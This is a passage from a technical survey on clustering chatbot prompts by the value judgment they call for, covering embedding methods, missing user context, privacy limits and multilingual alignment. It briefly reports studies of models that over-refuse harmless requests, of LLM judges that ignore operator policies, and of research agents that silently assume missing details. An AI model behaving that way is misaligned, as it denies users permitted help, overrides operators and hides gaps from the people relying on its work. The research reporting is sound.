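$$\ell_{ij}=\begin{cases}D_{ij}^2 & \text{if they have the same label}\\ \max(0,\,m-D_{ij})^2 & \text{if they have different labels}\end{cases}$$

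Texts with different labels add nothing to the loss once they are at least *m* apart. A second term penalises discarding information from the original embedding.

With an ordinary embedding model called UAE, GSTransform raised the V-measure for grouping news articles by topic and country from 53 to 74. On customer messages compared by emotion or intent, the score rose from 36 to 97 out of 100. On toxic comments, the share of correct comparisons rose only from 55% to 63%; guessing would get 50%. Toxicity is closer to a value judgment than the other attributes, so the weaker result is a reason for caution.

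Removing the summaries lowered the average score across three datasets from 74 to 57. The score on hate speech fell from 52 to 16, because ordinary embeddings did not separate hateful texts from others. GSTransform therefore still needs decision summaries, but it can extend a few thousand of them to a whole collection. At the 2024 prices for Clio, 3,000 summaries would cost $1.35, compared with $450 for a million, though labelling the sample would add a little to that.

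Like other methods that write categories from a sample, GSTransform can easily miss rare situations.

### Attention Relay

When a language model reads a text to answer a question, it gives some words more weight than others. Luo and Chatziafratis (2026), in *Lend Me Your Eyes*, pass these weights to an ordinary embedding model, without training either model. They call the method Attention Relay:

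1. The language model reads the text, then the question and a request for a one-word answer.
2. Just before it answers, the software records how much attention it pays to each token of the text. The software adds up the attention from all the parallel units in one layer and rescales the totals to sum to 1.
3. The two models may split words into different tokens, so the software spreads the weights over individual characters and adds them up again for the embedding model's tokens.
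4. It multiplies the embedding model's own weights by the new ones and rescales the result.

The last step is

$$r_i'=\frac{r_i\,\tilde w_i^{\,\beta}}{\sum_k r_k\,\tilde w_k^{\,\beta}}$$

Here *rᵢ* is the embedding model's own weight for token *i*, *w̃ᵢ* is the weight from the language model, and *β*, normally 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. Some embedding models average the token vectors *uᵢ*, so their new embedding is the sum of *rᵢ*′*uᵢ*. Others collect the text's meaning at a single token, and the software adjusts that token's attention in the same way.

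Suppose an embedding model gives equal weight to the 15 words of P1. "Won't take" then has 2/15 of the weight, or 13%. When asked whether anyone in the text is refusing something, the language model might put 60% of its attention on those two words. Their share of the embedding then becomes 60% with *β* = 1, and 94% with *β* = 2. P7 contains no refusal to emphasise, so the embeddings of P1 and P7 should move apart.

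Luo and Chatziafratis tested the method on customer messages that can be grouped by emotion or by intent. Each comparison involves a reference message, one that shares its emotion and one that shares its intent. In half of the test, the question is about emotion and the first of these is the correct answer; in the other half, it is about intent and the second is correct. An embedding that doesn't change with the question is therefore right in exactly half the cases and scores 100, while one that always follows the question scores 200. They also grouped news articles by topic and by country and combined the two V-measures.

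| Embedding model | Messages, ordinary | Messages, relayed | News, ordinary | News, relayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding without an instruction | 100 | 142.6 | 55.9 | 64.6 |
| BGE | 100 | 157.8 | 56.7 | 67.2 |
| GTE | 100 | 142.3 | 56.8 | 68.8 |
| MPNet | 100 | 135.6 | 56.7 | 66.3 |
| E5 | 100 | 125.3 | 54.3 | 67.1 |

When given an instruction in the format it was trained on, Qwen3-Embedding scored 190 on the messages and 68.4 on the news articles. The models using Attention Relay chose correctly in 63 to 79% of message comparisons, compared with 95% for Qwen3-Embedding. On news, one of them scored slightly higher than Qwen3-Embedding and the others scored nearly as high. An instruction-trained model is probably the better starting point for a developer who can use one, but Attention Relay is useful for testing a new question on an existing model.

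The gain depends on which words receive the weight. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each text or took them from another text, at most about a third of the gain remained.

### Holding an attribute and grouping by it

Luo and Chatziafratis showed that ordinary embeddings of the news articles already contained the location. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how to combine the numbers in an embedding. The probe identified the country with 94 to 96% accuracy. Attention Relay changed this accuracy by less than a percentage point, but raised the V-measure for clustering by location by 15 to 27 points. In the ordinary embeddings, location had too little influence on the distances between articles.

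A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose four articles have these two-number embeddings:

| | Japan | France |
|---|---|---|
| Business | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Sport | (10, 0) | (10, 1) |

A probe can separate the countries perfectly by checking whether the second number is above 0.5. K-means with two clusters will group the articles by topic, because that gives a sum of squared distances of 1, compared with 100 for grouping by country. Multiplying the second number by 20 leaves the probe perfect but raises the sum for grouping by topic to 400. The sum for grouping by country stays at 100, so k-means will now group the articles by country.

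This suggests a quick test of whether embeddings capture people's decisions. A developer could label a few hundred prompts by whether someone is refusing help, train a probe on the embeddings of prompts about some subjects, and test it on others. Testing on other subjects is important because a probe trained only on medical prompts might learn to recognise words about pills instead of refusal. If the probe works but the clusters don't separate prompts by refusal, giving that attribute more weight may be enough to fix them.

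If the probe fails, a linear transformation such as GSTransform is unlikely to help. It can enlarge a small difference between the embeddings of P1 and P7, but it can't create one. Attention Relay might still help, because it changes the weights before the embedding is finished. It raised the probe's accuracy by 3 to 11 points in a test on single sentences, where averaging had diluted the relevant entity.

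### Attributes that a text only implies

Luo and Chatziafratis also separated articles that name the country or its people from articles that only imply the location. For four of the five embedding models, the gain in clustering by location was two to six times larger when the article named the country or its people. Qwen3-Embedding, the only one of the five built from a language model, gained about as much in both cases.

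Attention Relay can select content but can't add any. If an article mentions Osaka but not Japan, a language model that has learned that Osaka is in Japan can still pass on only a high weight for the word "Osaka". Whether the article's embedding is close to those of other articles about Japan depends on what the embedding model has learned.

Decisions that users leave unstated may cause the same difficulty. For example, a user might ask, "How do I get a tablet into Dad's yoghurt without him noticing?" A language model could infer that the father would object, but the most it could emphasise is "without him noticing", which would also fit a prompt about a surprise party. This inference is based only on news articles, and the two sets of articles may have differed in other ways. Decisions could be harder than locations because they rarely have a standard name, or a better embedding model could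 remove most of the difference, as the result for Qwen3-Embedding suggests.

Other evidence also suggests that embeddings are weak at capturing implied meaning. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested embeddings on seven datasets covering tasks such as recognizing indirect answers, political stance and implicit hate speech. A word-counting method averaged 62.2% accuracy, smaller embedding models reached 64.8 to 69.8%, and models built from language models reached 73.5 to 75.2%. Sun and colleagues call the improvements marginal, which is fair for the smaller models but understates the gain of up to 13 points for those built from language models. They also warn that a model that follows instructions may still miss what a text implies.

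A model can add implied content to an embedding by generating something first. Tsai and colleagues trained a model to generate blends of possible words instead of readable text. For the message "Why is it so hard to track down this card?", an instruction about emotion led to "frustrating" and "struggle", neither of which appears in the message. But two versions of the model scored only 52 and 65 out of 100, compared with 90 for InBedder, on a variant of the customer-message test where ignoring the instruction gives at most 50.

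### Choosing features with a sparse autoencoder

A developer can also choose which features of a text to compare instead of writing an instruction. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) run each text through a language model, Llama 3.3 70B. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained for this purpose, then converts the model's internal activity into values for 65,536 features, most of them zero. Another language model labels each feature by comparing phrases that activate it with phrases that don't.

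To group texts by a particular aspect, the software keeps only the features whose labels resemble a phrase the developer supplies. It then compares two texts by the number of features they share, divided by the number that either of them has. Suppose these are the features of three prompts:

| Prompt | Features |
|---|---|
| P1 | medicine, food, parent, refusal |
| P2 | money, sibling, refusal |
| P7 | medicine, food, parent, doctor's advice |

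With all the features, P1 has a similarity of 3/5 with P7 and 1/6 with P2. If the developer keeps only "refusal" and "doctor's advice", the similarity with P7 falls to 0 and the similarity with P2 rises to 1. The example assumes that the autoencoder has learned a suitable feature and that this feature is active for both P1 and P2, even though P2 contains no mention of the sister objecting.

Jiang and colleagues tried to group 1,000 solutions to maths problems by style of reasoning. Even with an instruction to do this, INSTRUCTOR grouped them by content, such as time, money or counting objects. The selected features produced groups that differed in how the solutions explained their steps. When the researchers asked for film descriptions grouped by how they portrayed characters, INSTRUCTOR grouped them by genre instead. INSTRUCTOR dates from 2022, so these comparisons don't show that newer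 instruction-trained models would fail.

The method did not recover the sentiment and emotion labels in two collections of tweets, whichever features the researchers selected. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder may have learned many features for one emotion and few for another, so it separates kinds of sadness more clearly than it separates sadness from surprise. The same could happen with kinds of refusal. Also, only 61,521 of the features had labels, possibly because the company that made the autoencoder had removed many features related to harm, which a developer looking for dangerous situations might need.

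### What the benchmarks test

The main tests cover these attributes:

| Test | Texts | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| NYT | News articles | Topic, country |
| IntentEmotion | Customer messages | Intent, emotion |
| FewRel, FewNerd, FewEvent | Sentences | Type of relation, entity or event |
| Toxic Conversations, Multi-HateCheck | Comments and short texts | Toxicity, hate speech |
| P-Stance, Political Bias | Political texts | Stance, ideology |

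None of them tests whether two prompts call for the same value judgment. Labels for toxicity and hate speech involve a moral standard for the text itself, not for how an assistant should answer it. Jiang and colleagues' search test includes a query for prompts that pose an ethical dilemma, but a system could find every such prompt without identifying which ones need the same response.

IntentEmotion does offer a good format for a better test. P1 could be the reference, P2 the prompt that shares its judgment, and P7 the prompt that shares its topic. The embedding should put P1 closer to P2 when the instruction concerns the judgment and closer to P7 when the instruction concerns the topic. Luo and Chatziafratis used 2,038 comparisons for each question, but a few hundred labeled by people would be enough to detect a large difference between methods.

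### Cost and auditability

The methods differ in how much work a new question requires and in what a reviewer can check afterwards.

| Method | Work for each new question | What a reviewer can read |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained embedding | Embed every prompt again | Only the prompts that end up nearby |
| GSTransform | Summarise and label about 3,000 prompts | Summaries and labels for the sample |
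| Attention Relay | Run both models on every prompt | The weight on each word |
| Sparse autoencoder | Select different features | The features two prompts share |
| Decision summaries | Write a summary of every prompt | A sentence about each prompt |

Attention Relay took roughly 6 to 11 milliseconds per news article and question on one high-end graphics processor. At that rate, a million texts would take about one and a half to three hours per question. InBedder is slower. Feng and colleagues found that its larger version needed more than eight hours to process 67,100 patents for one instruction, while GSTransform needed 87 seconds once the ordinary embeddings existed. A sparse autoencoder needs a compute-intensive first pass through a large language model, but a developer can reuse the features for any number of questions.

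Written summaries cost more to produce than embeddings, but they are much easier to check. If the summary of P1 leaves out the father's refusal, a reviewer can see the omission and correct the instructions. The equivalent error in an embedding is hard to find because the embedding is a list of a thousand or more numbers. Xu and colleagues make a similar argument for written category definitions, which give every member of a cluster a shared description that people can read. The word weights from Attention Relay can partly substitute for a summary, but they show only which words counted, and a heavy weight on "pills" could mean many things.

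Summaries don't always improve the groups. When Tsai and colleagues had a language model expand texts before embedding them with the E5-Mistral model, the score rose from 49 to 59 on customer messages but fell from 65 to 61 on news articles.

Instruction-following embeddings make more sense than written summaries for exploration, when a developer may want to try dozens of questions before choosing one. Once a question looks promising, summaries are worth the few hundred dollars that a million of them cost, because the people who have to approve the situation types can read and dispute them.

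## When the prompt does not reveal the situation

Every method so far works from what the user wrote, but two people can send the same words in situations that call for different answers. The user in P1 says only that their father won't take his blood pressure pills. Some people who send that message have a father who understands the drug and objects to it. Others have a father with dementia whose doctor has approved crushing the pills, as in P7, and don't think to mention it.

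### Kinds of off-text context

Off-text context means facts that affect the right response but do not appear in the prompt. The table gives one example of each main kind. The question about zolpidem, a sleeping pill, comes from *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025), and the other examples are invented. The operator is the company that builds a product on the model.

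| Missing fact | Prompt | Why the right answer may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Age | How can I lose 10 kilos by summer? | The user may be 13 or 45 |
| Health | How much zolpidem would be dangerous to take? | The user may be curious or severely depressed |
| Role | How do I hold down someone who is lashing out? | The user may be a psychiatric nurse or an angry partner |
| Operator's instructions | Describe the murder in detail. | The operator may serve crime reporters or schools |
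| Product | I want to buy 12 bottles of beer. | A chatbot can only advise, but a shopping agent can place the order |
| Earlier conversations | Is it fine to fast for three days? | The user may have mentioned an ulcer last month |
| Attached files | Can I take these together? | The photo may show two vitamins or two drugs that interact |
| Local law | Can I record my boss without telling her? | Some places allow this and others don't |

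The user's culture can be hidden in the same way. The software that runs the assistant usually has information about the product, along with the operator's instructions and any attached files, even if an analyst's collection of prompts leaves them out. Often only the user knows the facts about their health or role. An analyst can include earlier turns of the same conversation, because they are text.

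### The error that no grouping can remove

Suppose that each person who sends a text *x* needs one of two responses, and let *p*(*x*) be the share for whom the first response is right. A rule that sees only the text has to treat all these people alike. If it gives the first response, it errs for 1 − *p*(*x*) of them. If it gives the second, it errs for *p*(*x*). Choosing between the responses at random produces an error somewhere between these two. The error for each text is therefore at least the smaller one, and averaging over all messages gives

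$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\min(p(x),\,1-p(x))\big]$$

Suppose 30% of the people who send P1 are in P7's position but don't say so. They should get practical help, and the response to everyone else should raise the father's refusal. The best rule is to always raise the refusal, which is wrong for 30% of senders.

Finer clustering helps only until it reaches this limit. If half the messages in a cluster are P1 and half are P7, raising the refusal is right for 70% of the P1 messages and none of the P7 messages, or 35% overall. The best single judgment for the cluster is therefore to give practical help, which is wrong 35% of the time. Splitting the cluster into P1 and P7 lowers the error to 30% for P1 and zero for P7, an average of 15%. No further split can lower it, because the remaining errors all come from people who sent identical words. Even a better embedding model would give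 those words the same embedding. A language model might summarise them differently each time, but the differences would not depend on whether a doctor had approved.

Real users vary their wording, and some wordings hint at the user's situation. People following a doctor's instructions, for example, may be more likely to ask how to crush the pills than whether they can. Such clues move *p*(*x*) closer to 0 or 1 and lower the limit, so a good method will use them. But nobody can work out *p*(*x*) from the prompts alone. To replace the invented 30% with a real figure, a developer would have to ask a sample of users about their circumstances.

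The formula also counts all errors equally. Suppose 2% of the people who ask about dangerous amounts of zolpidem are at risk of suicide, and a plain factual answer is right for the other 98%. If giving that answer to someone at risk is 100 times as bad as being too cautious with someone who is just curious, the plain answer does about twice as much harm as the cautious one (0.02 × 100 = 2, against 0.98). A panel should therefore be told who might be sending a prompt, as well as what most senders want.

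### How context changes judgments

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people judge answers differently when they know more about the user. Three language models agreed that 1,881 (53%) of 3,580 queries from five collections used to test chatbots needed more context. One example is "Is coffee good for you?", where the answer may depend on whether the user has high blood pressure. The models wrote follow-up questions with possible answers. In a check on 154 queries, about 76% of the questions were considered important by most reviewers.

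Three people then judged each comparison between two models' answers. Agreement was higher with context for all three pairs of models, but only one increase, from 66% to 75%, was statistically significant. This suggests that panel members sometimes disagree because they imagine different users. For P1, one member may picture a stubborn but competent man and another a man with dementia. Asking members what they assumed would help a developer distinguish these disagreements from disagreements about values.

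Context also changed which model people preferred. Without it, they chose Gemini 1.5 Flash over GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When both the models and the judges had the context, GPT-4o won by 53% to 33%. But when only the judges had it, Gemini still led by 51% to 41%. Most of the reversal therefore seems to have come from GPT-4o adapting its answers to the context better, rather than from people changing their minds about the original answers.

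*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about safety. It pairs each of 450 harmful-looking requests with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each combination, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab's page on the benchmark. Context significantly affected whether people thought the assistant should answer (*p* < 0.0001). The researchers chose contexts meant to make a request safe or unsafe, so the result shows that the same text can call for different answers, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

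### Health and money advice

Two studies measured how facts about the user change the safety ratings of answers. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), professionals invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A language model then scored answers to health and finance questions from 1 to 7, first without a user's profile and then with it. For highly vulnerable users, the profile lowered the scores of the same answers from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe). For users with low vulnerability, scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. The study did not check the model's scores against expert judgments, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

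*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) applied the same scoring method to real conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In 5,657 of the 15,555 conversations about health, the user had revealed something relevant, such as a chronic illness, in an earlier conversation. A model scored ChatGPT's answers in these 5,657 conversations with and without a profile built from the user's earlier ones.

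Adding the profile raised the share of conversations rated high-risk by 13 to 17 percentage points in each country. About one in four conversations rated low-risk without the profile were rated high-risk with it. Only 6 to 10% of those first rated high-risk changed to low-risk.

Some of this increase may come from the scoring instructions. Under the second set, the model had to consider whether an answer was safe for this particular person, which could have made it stricter whatever the profile contained. Scoring each conversation with a different user's profile would have shown how much the facts themselves mattered. The 5,657 conversations were also riskier than average. The one-in-four figure doesn't measure the error limit, because that would require many people who had sent the same text. Still, the figure is the best available evidence that missing facts often matter in real health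 advice.

Without profiles, 28 to 38% of fitness conversations were high-risk, so fitness looked like one of the safest categories. With profiles, the share was 55 to 68%, at least as high as for questions about symptoms. A developer who used the text alone to decide which clusters needed a panel's attention would probably have ranked fitness near the bottom.

### Adding metadata and history

The simplest remedy is to record metadata, such as the product or the user's country, as extra facets. Extracting it takes almost no work because the software already has it. For instance, Counts and colleagues sorted Copilot users into occupational groups by job title and compared what each group asked for.

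With metadata *z*, the limit becomes E[min(*p*(*x*, *z*), 1 − *p*(*x*, *z*))], which is never higher than before. Suppose a quarter of the people who send P1 use an app for care homes, where 90% have a doctor's approval, and the rest use a general chatbot, where 10% do. The overall share is still 30%, but the assistant can now give practical help in the app and raise the refusal in the chatbot, which lowers the error to 10%. If the shares were 40% in one product and 20% in another, with equal numbers of senders, the error would stay at 30%, because most people in both products would still need the same response.

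Extra facets also spread the available judgments more thinly. Four products and three age bands would turn 100 situation types into 1,200.

The assistant also has to act on the facts it receives. In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 14,000 scenarios about subjects such as health, money and relationships. They scored the responses out of 5 for risk, empathy and fit to the user. Adding details such as the user's age, mental health and finances raised the average score from 2.8 to 4.0. This is a large improvement, but empathy and fit would be expected to improve when a model knows more about the user.

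A stricter test by In and colleagues produced much worse results. They gave 18 models a user's profile and a request that was dangerous only for that kind of user. On average, the models refused 18.6% of these requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, refusing 63.8%, but it also refused 30.5% of harmless requests. Newer models would probably do better. The test also counted only a refusal as safe, which is a debatable value judgment. For example, one user with an arson conviction asked about starting a fire quickly. That person may want to go camping, and a panel might reasonably prefer a cautious answer to a refusal.

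Models can also fail to follow operators' instructions about what to allow. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 models that judge whether requests are safe. It notes that journalists need to write about violence and drug use, which general chatbots often restrict. When the safety policy in the instructions changed, the models mostly kept to the standards they had learned in training. The models were better at using explanations of unfamiliar slang, which raised their F1 scores by an average of 0.06. A developer who uses a language model to sort prompts by operator policy should therefore test it on policies that conflict with its usual standards.

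Conversation history can supply facts that metadata doesn't. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that in most of the high-risk cases they examined, the user had already disclosed the facts ChatGPT needed. ChatGPT had used them to adjust the tone and content of its answers, but had not added warnings or suggested seeing a doctor. Extracting these facts would take about as much work as adding any other facet. But history was available for only 36% of the health conversations, and new users have no history to draw on.

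Developers also can't rely on users to volunteer the facts. Kempermann and colleagues added as many as five personal details to each prompt. For highly vulnerable users, the safety score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score the answers received when the judge did not see the profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the details that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they were most likely to mention, partly because the two lists were nearly the same.

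### Splitting a cluster by the missing fact

A developer can also create two versions of a situation type, each filling in the missing fact differently. One panel would judge P1 knowing that a doctor had approved hidden medication, and another would judge it knowing that the father was competent and had refused. The assistant would then apply whichever judgment fits the facts it has.

Splitting a situation type by a fact works only when the assistant can find out that fact. If a language model has to guess it from the prompt, the original limit still applies. Each split therefore needs a third judgment for cases where the fact remains unknown. With three values per fact (yes, no and unknown), two facts produce nine versions of a situation type and three facts produce 27.

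To keep this manageable, a developer should split only by facts that change what people want the assistant to do. Follow-up questions like those of Malaviya and colleagues are an easy way to find candidate facts. For P1, a model might suggest asking about the father's age, his diagnosis, the doctor's advice and the type of tablet. The type of tablet affects whether crushing it is safe but not whether hiding it is acceptable, so it belongs in the guidance for every version rather than in a separate split.

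### A judgment that tells the assistant to ask

A panel may decide that the assistant should ask about the missing fact before answering. For P1, the assistant could ask whether the father understands what he is refusing and whether a doctor knows. The error limit doesn't apply then, because the final answer depends on the user's reply as well as the original text.

Asking inconveniences every user, including those who would have received the right answer anyway. Suppose each question is a tenth as bad as a wrong answer, and 5% of users still get the wrong answer because their reply is misleading. For every 100 people who send P1, asking is then as bad as 15 wrong answers, while the best fixed response gives 30. If only 5% of senders were in P7's position, the fixed response would give 5 wrong answers, and asking would not be worthwhile unless those errors were especially serious.

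Wu and colleagues built an agent that chooses which facts to ask for. It raised scores by up to 31.6% and asked an average of 2.7 questions. Asking that many seems reasonable before advice on leaving a partner, but most people would find it tiresome before advice on a diet.

Models don't reliably ask for missing details on their own. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details such as the time period or a technical term from requests to three AI research agents. The answers met the original need less well, but the evidence they cited was about as accurate as before, so a reader would have little reason to suspect a problem. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing the gap, and when they did, they mostly stated an assumption and continued. In three of the four conditions, those answers lost more quality than the ones where the agent noticed nothing,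 possibly because the agents noticed the gaps that were hardest to fill. Nobody had told these agents to ask, so a judgment that explicitly required a question might work better.

The assistant could also answer for both situations at once. For P1, it could explain why a competent adult's refusal matters, then say how to crush the pills if a doctor has approved it. This saves a turn, but it also gives the instructions to someone who intends to ignore the refusal. Asking first only partly prevents this, since the user can falsely claim that a doctor agreed.

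### The conflict with privacy

Many of the facts that would separate situations, such as a diagnosis, an age or living in a small town, also help identify people. By design, Clio leaves such details out of its summaries and drops small clusters. A model then removes any cluster whose description still contains private information, which Tamkin and colleagues define broadly enough to include information about a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. Clio also doesn't support analysis by geography, so it can't divide prompts by local law. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that these protections limit how much detail they can extract and may hide some important clusters.

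As an analyst adds facets, groups quickly become too small to meet minimum size rules. Counts and colleagues reported only figures based on at least five users from five organisations. Suppose a cluster contains 200 people who ask about hiding medicine. Dividing them by ten countries, four age bands and two sexes produces 80 groups averaging 2.5 people, and most would fall below even a threshold of five.

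Relaxing the protections also carries risks. For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the size thresholds or the final check, and can link results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see those results, so a large panel could not work under the same conditions. Researchers have also looked for ways to extract private information from summaries like Clio's, as in *CLIOPATRA* (2026), so more detailed summaries may not be safe even if they contain no names.

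A narrower question can avoid much of the conflict. An analyst could extract only whether a doctor has approved hidden medication ("yes", "no" or "not stated") and leave out the diagnosis and the family's circumstances. Panels can also judge invented cases that specify the missing fact, which requires no private data. The assistant can then apply those judgments using what it already knows about the user, without passing that information to analysts. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that any profiles used this way could stay on the user's device, expire or remain under the user's control.

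Even full access to the data would not reveal every relevant fact. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio "cannot definitively determine user intentions behind a request", because people may misrepresent what they want or spread a harmful project across several models. A user who plans to secretly medicate a competent father can send P7 word for word, including what it says about dementia and the doctor.

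## Prompts in different languages and from different cultures

P8 is a Spanish translation of P1 (a father refuses his pills), so a good grouping should normally keep the two together. The embedding may separate them just because one is in Spanish. The opposite mistake can happen if the pipeline turns every prompt into an English summary and loses details about users' families and communities that would change the right answer.

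### Embeddings that group by language

A multilingual embedding model places texts in many languages in one space, so a developer can compare P1 with P8 directly. But these models often place texts in the same language too close together. Roy, Constant and colleagues (2020), in *LAReQA*, call this same-language bias and define two standards for a model:

- **Weak alignment:** for any text, the closest text in another language is the most relevant one in that language.
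- **Strong alignment:** relevant texts are closer than irrelevant ones, whatever their language.

Suppose P1 has a similarity of 0.6 with P8, 0.4 with every other Spanish prompt and 0.7 with an English question about side effects. These similarities are consistent with weak alignment, because P8 is the closest Spanish prompt, but they violate strong alignment, because a less relevant English prompt is even closer. Clustering needs strong alignment because the algorithm compares all the prompts at once.

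Roy and colleagues tested how well models find answers in a pool of 11 languages, where each question had a correct answer in every language. They trained one version of a model on questions and answers in the same language, and another on pairs that could mix languages. A simple classifier could tell English embeddings from Chinese ones 99.2% of the time for the same-language version and 54.0% of the time, barely above chance, for the mixed-language version. On a ranking score where 1 is perfect, the same-language version scored 0.23 and the mixed-language version 0.66. But when the pool contained only answers in the question's own language, the same-language version scored higher, at 0.85 against 0.79. A developer who tests models one language at a time could therefore choose the model that separates languages most.

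Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *LANGSAE EDITING*, found that multilingual-e5-large, a more recent model, has a strong bias toward passages in the same language as the question. When they searched a pool with equal numbers of passages in ten languages, the top 20 results for Chinese questions included an average of 17.0 wrong answers in Chinese and only 0.4 in the other nine languages combined.

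Embeddings may also misrepresent conversations that switch language. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) reports that the first segment of a document influences its embedding most, and that English segments remain well represented wherever they appear. If a user opens in English and then describes a father's refusal in Spanish, the embedding may mostly reflect the opening.

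### Removing language from the embedding

This bias also affects clusters. In *Refining Dimensions for Improving Clustering-based Cross-lingual Topic Models*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran BERTopic on thesis abstracts in English and Chinese. BERTopic produced one topic about cells and proteins in English and another in Chinese, and did the same for finance.

They traced the problem to language-dependent dimensions, which are entries in the embedding whose values differ systematically between languages. To find them, they compare each entry's average in the two languages with a *t*-test, which in its usual form is

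$$t=\frac{\bar e_1-\bar e_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/m_1+s_2^2/m_2}}$$

Here *ē*₁ and *ē*₂ are the averages, *s*₁² and *s*₂² the variances, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ the numbers of documents. Entries with the largest differences carry the most information about language. UMAP made the differences larger.

Chang and colleagues replace UMAP with singular value decomposition, which re-expresses the embeddings along perpendicular directions and concentrates the language difference in a few of them. One version deletes the direction with the largest *t*. A more cautious version keeps every direction but puts them all on the same scale, so that language can't dominate the distances. K-means then clusters the result.

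They measured how often a topic's top words in one language occur in the same or related documents as its top words in the other, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the thesis abstracts, this score rose from −0.24 with the original embeddings to 0.18 with deletion and 0.17 with rescaling. The gains were smaller for news (from 0.02 to 0.09 with either version) and product reviews (from 0.01 to 0.03 with deletion and 0.04 with rescaling). The scores are based on the topics' top words, so they don't measure how many documents moved to the right cluster.

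Deleting a language direction from prompt embeddings can also delete information about content. Tamkin and colleagues found that Japanese and Chinese conversations with Claude are more likely than others to discuss elder care. In such a sample, the direction that best separates Japanese from English would probably also carry some information about elder care. A developer can reduce this risk by finding the direction from translated pairs, which have the same content in both languages.

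Kim and colleagues' method handles more than two languages. They train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings, find features that are active in at least 99.9% of the texts in a language, set them to zero and rebuild the embedding. For Chinese questions, the wrong answers in Chinese fell from 17.0 to 5.3, while those in other languages rose from 0.4 to 7.9. Average ranking quality across the ten languages rose from 0.54 to 0.65, though Russian hardly improved. Editing a million embeddings would take less than a minute, but the method requires knowing the language of each text.

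### Claim2Vec

Another remedy is to train the embedding model on matching texts in different languages. *Claim2Vec* (Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) does this for factual claims, grouping claims that the same fact-check could settle. This grouping criterion is close to the purpose of a situation type.

They further trained BGE-M3, a multilingual model, on 28,000 pairs of similar claims, mostly about politics. They tested it on claims mainly about COVID-19, so good results couldn't come just from memorizing the training topics. The largest test had about 42,400 claims in 64 languages, which belonged in 15,988 groups.

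| | BGE-M3 | Claim2Vec |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters produced | 17,922 | 16,338 |
| Splitting errors | 8,474 | 6,383 |
| Merging errors | 3,495 | 3,258 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.610 | 0.626 |

Splitting errors fell by 25% and merging errors by 7%. Agreement with the correct groups improved much more for groups that mixed languages than for groups in one language. Size alone didn't help. A model with 9 billion parameters had an index of only 0.479, while BGE-M3 has fewer than 0.6 billion. Even after training, error rates were consistently higher for languages such as Dutch, Czech and Greek than for English, Spanish or Arabic.

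This is good evidence that training can bring P1 and P8 together. But the correct groups probably miss some matches across languages, because the researchers built them from pairs that an earlier search had found to be close. Two versions of a claim also share a subject, so the results are weak evidence of whether the model would group P8 with P2 (a sister spends her savings on a psychic).

### What current multilingual scores measure

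Multilingual models keep improving on general benchmarks. Google's Gemini Embedding 2 averaged 69.9 on a benchmark that covers more than 250 languages, compared with 68.3 for its predecessor (*Gemini Embedding 2*, 2026). *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 61.4 to 65.5 for several models with fewer than a billion parameters.

These averages combine ten kinds of task, and a model can do well on many of them while keeping languages apart. Gong (2026), in *Benchmarking Cross-Lingual Semantic Alignment in Multilingual Embeddings*, proposes a more direct measure:

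$$SA=\frac{D_{\text{intra}}}{D_{\text{intra}}+D_{\text{inter}}}$$

*D*_intra is the average cosine distance between different words in the same language, and *D*_inter is the average distance between translations of the same word. The best of 13 models, an older one trained on translations, scored 0.70. Models built from language models averaged about 0.55 to 0.61, and larger versions did little better. Gong tested only single words in English and Chinese, so scores for whole prompts could differ. A score above 0.5 is also a low standard for clustering, because it only requires translations to be closer than an average pair of different words in the same language, while clustering requires P1 to be closer to P8 than to the most similar English prompts.

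Fine distinctions are harder to preserve across languages. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) takes an English sentence such as "The doctor believes the treatment works", changes one part of its meaning, and tests whether models place a translation of the original closer to the original or to the altered version. Across more than 275 languages, models detected added negation best and did worse on changes such as swapping who did what to whom. Such swaps matter for value judgments, because a son hiding pills from his father is in a different situation from a son whose father hides pills from him. Accuracy was about 15% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, and lower for languages with less training text.

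Results for one language may not apply to another. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) found that Qwen3-Embedding matched German with English very well but did worse with French and Hindi. For Slavic languages, *Dataset Scarcity Limits Robust Evaluation of Multilingual Embedding Models* (2026) concludes that only one task, matching translated sentences, has enough test data to rank models reliably. Developers will often have to run tests in the languages their users write in.

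### What English summaries leave out

Translating everything into English avoids most of these problems. In Roy and colleagues' test, translation followed by an English-trained model scored 0.72, better than any multilingual embedding. Clio does much the same by summarising every conversation in English, and Tamkin and colleagues report how well it then sorted invented conversations in 15 languages:

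| Accuracy | Languages |
|---|---|
| 95.0–95.4% | English, Ukrainian, Spanish |
| 94.1–94.4% | Japanese, Mandarin Chinese, French, Russian, Hindi, Portuguese, Catalan |
| 93.5–93.9% | Armenian, Arabic, Afrikaans, Turkish |
| 92.7% | Georgian |

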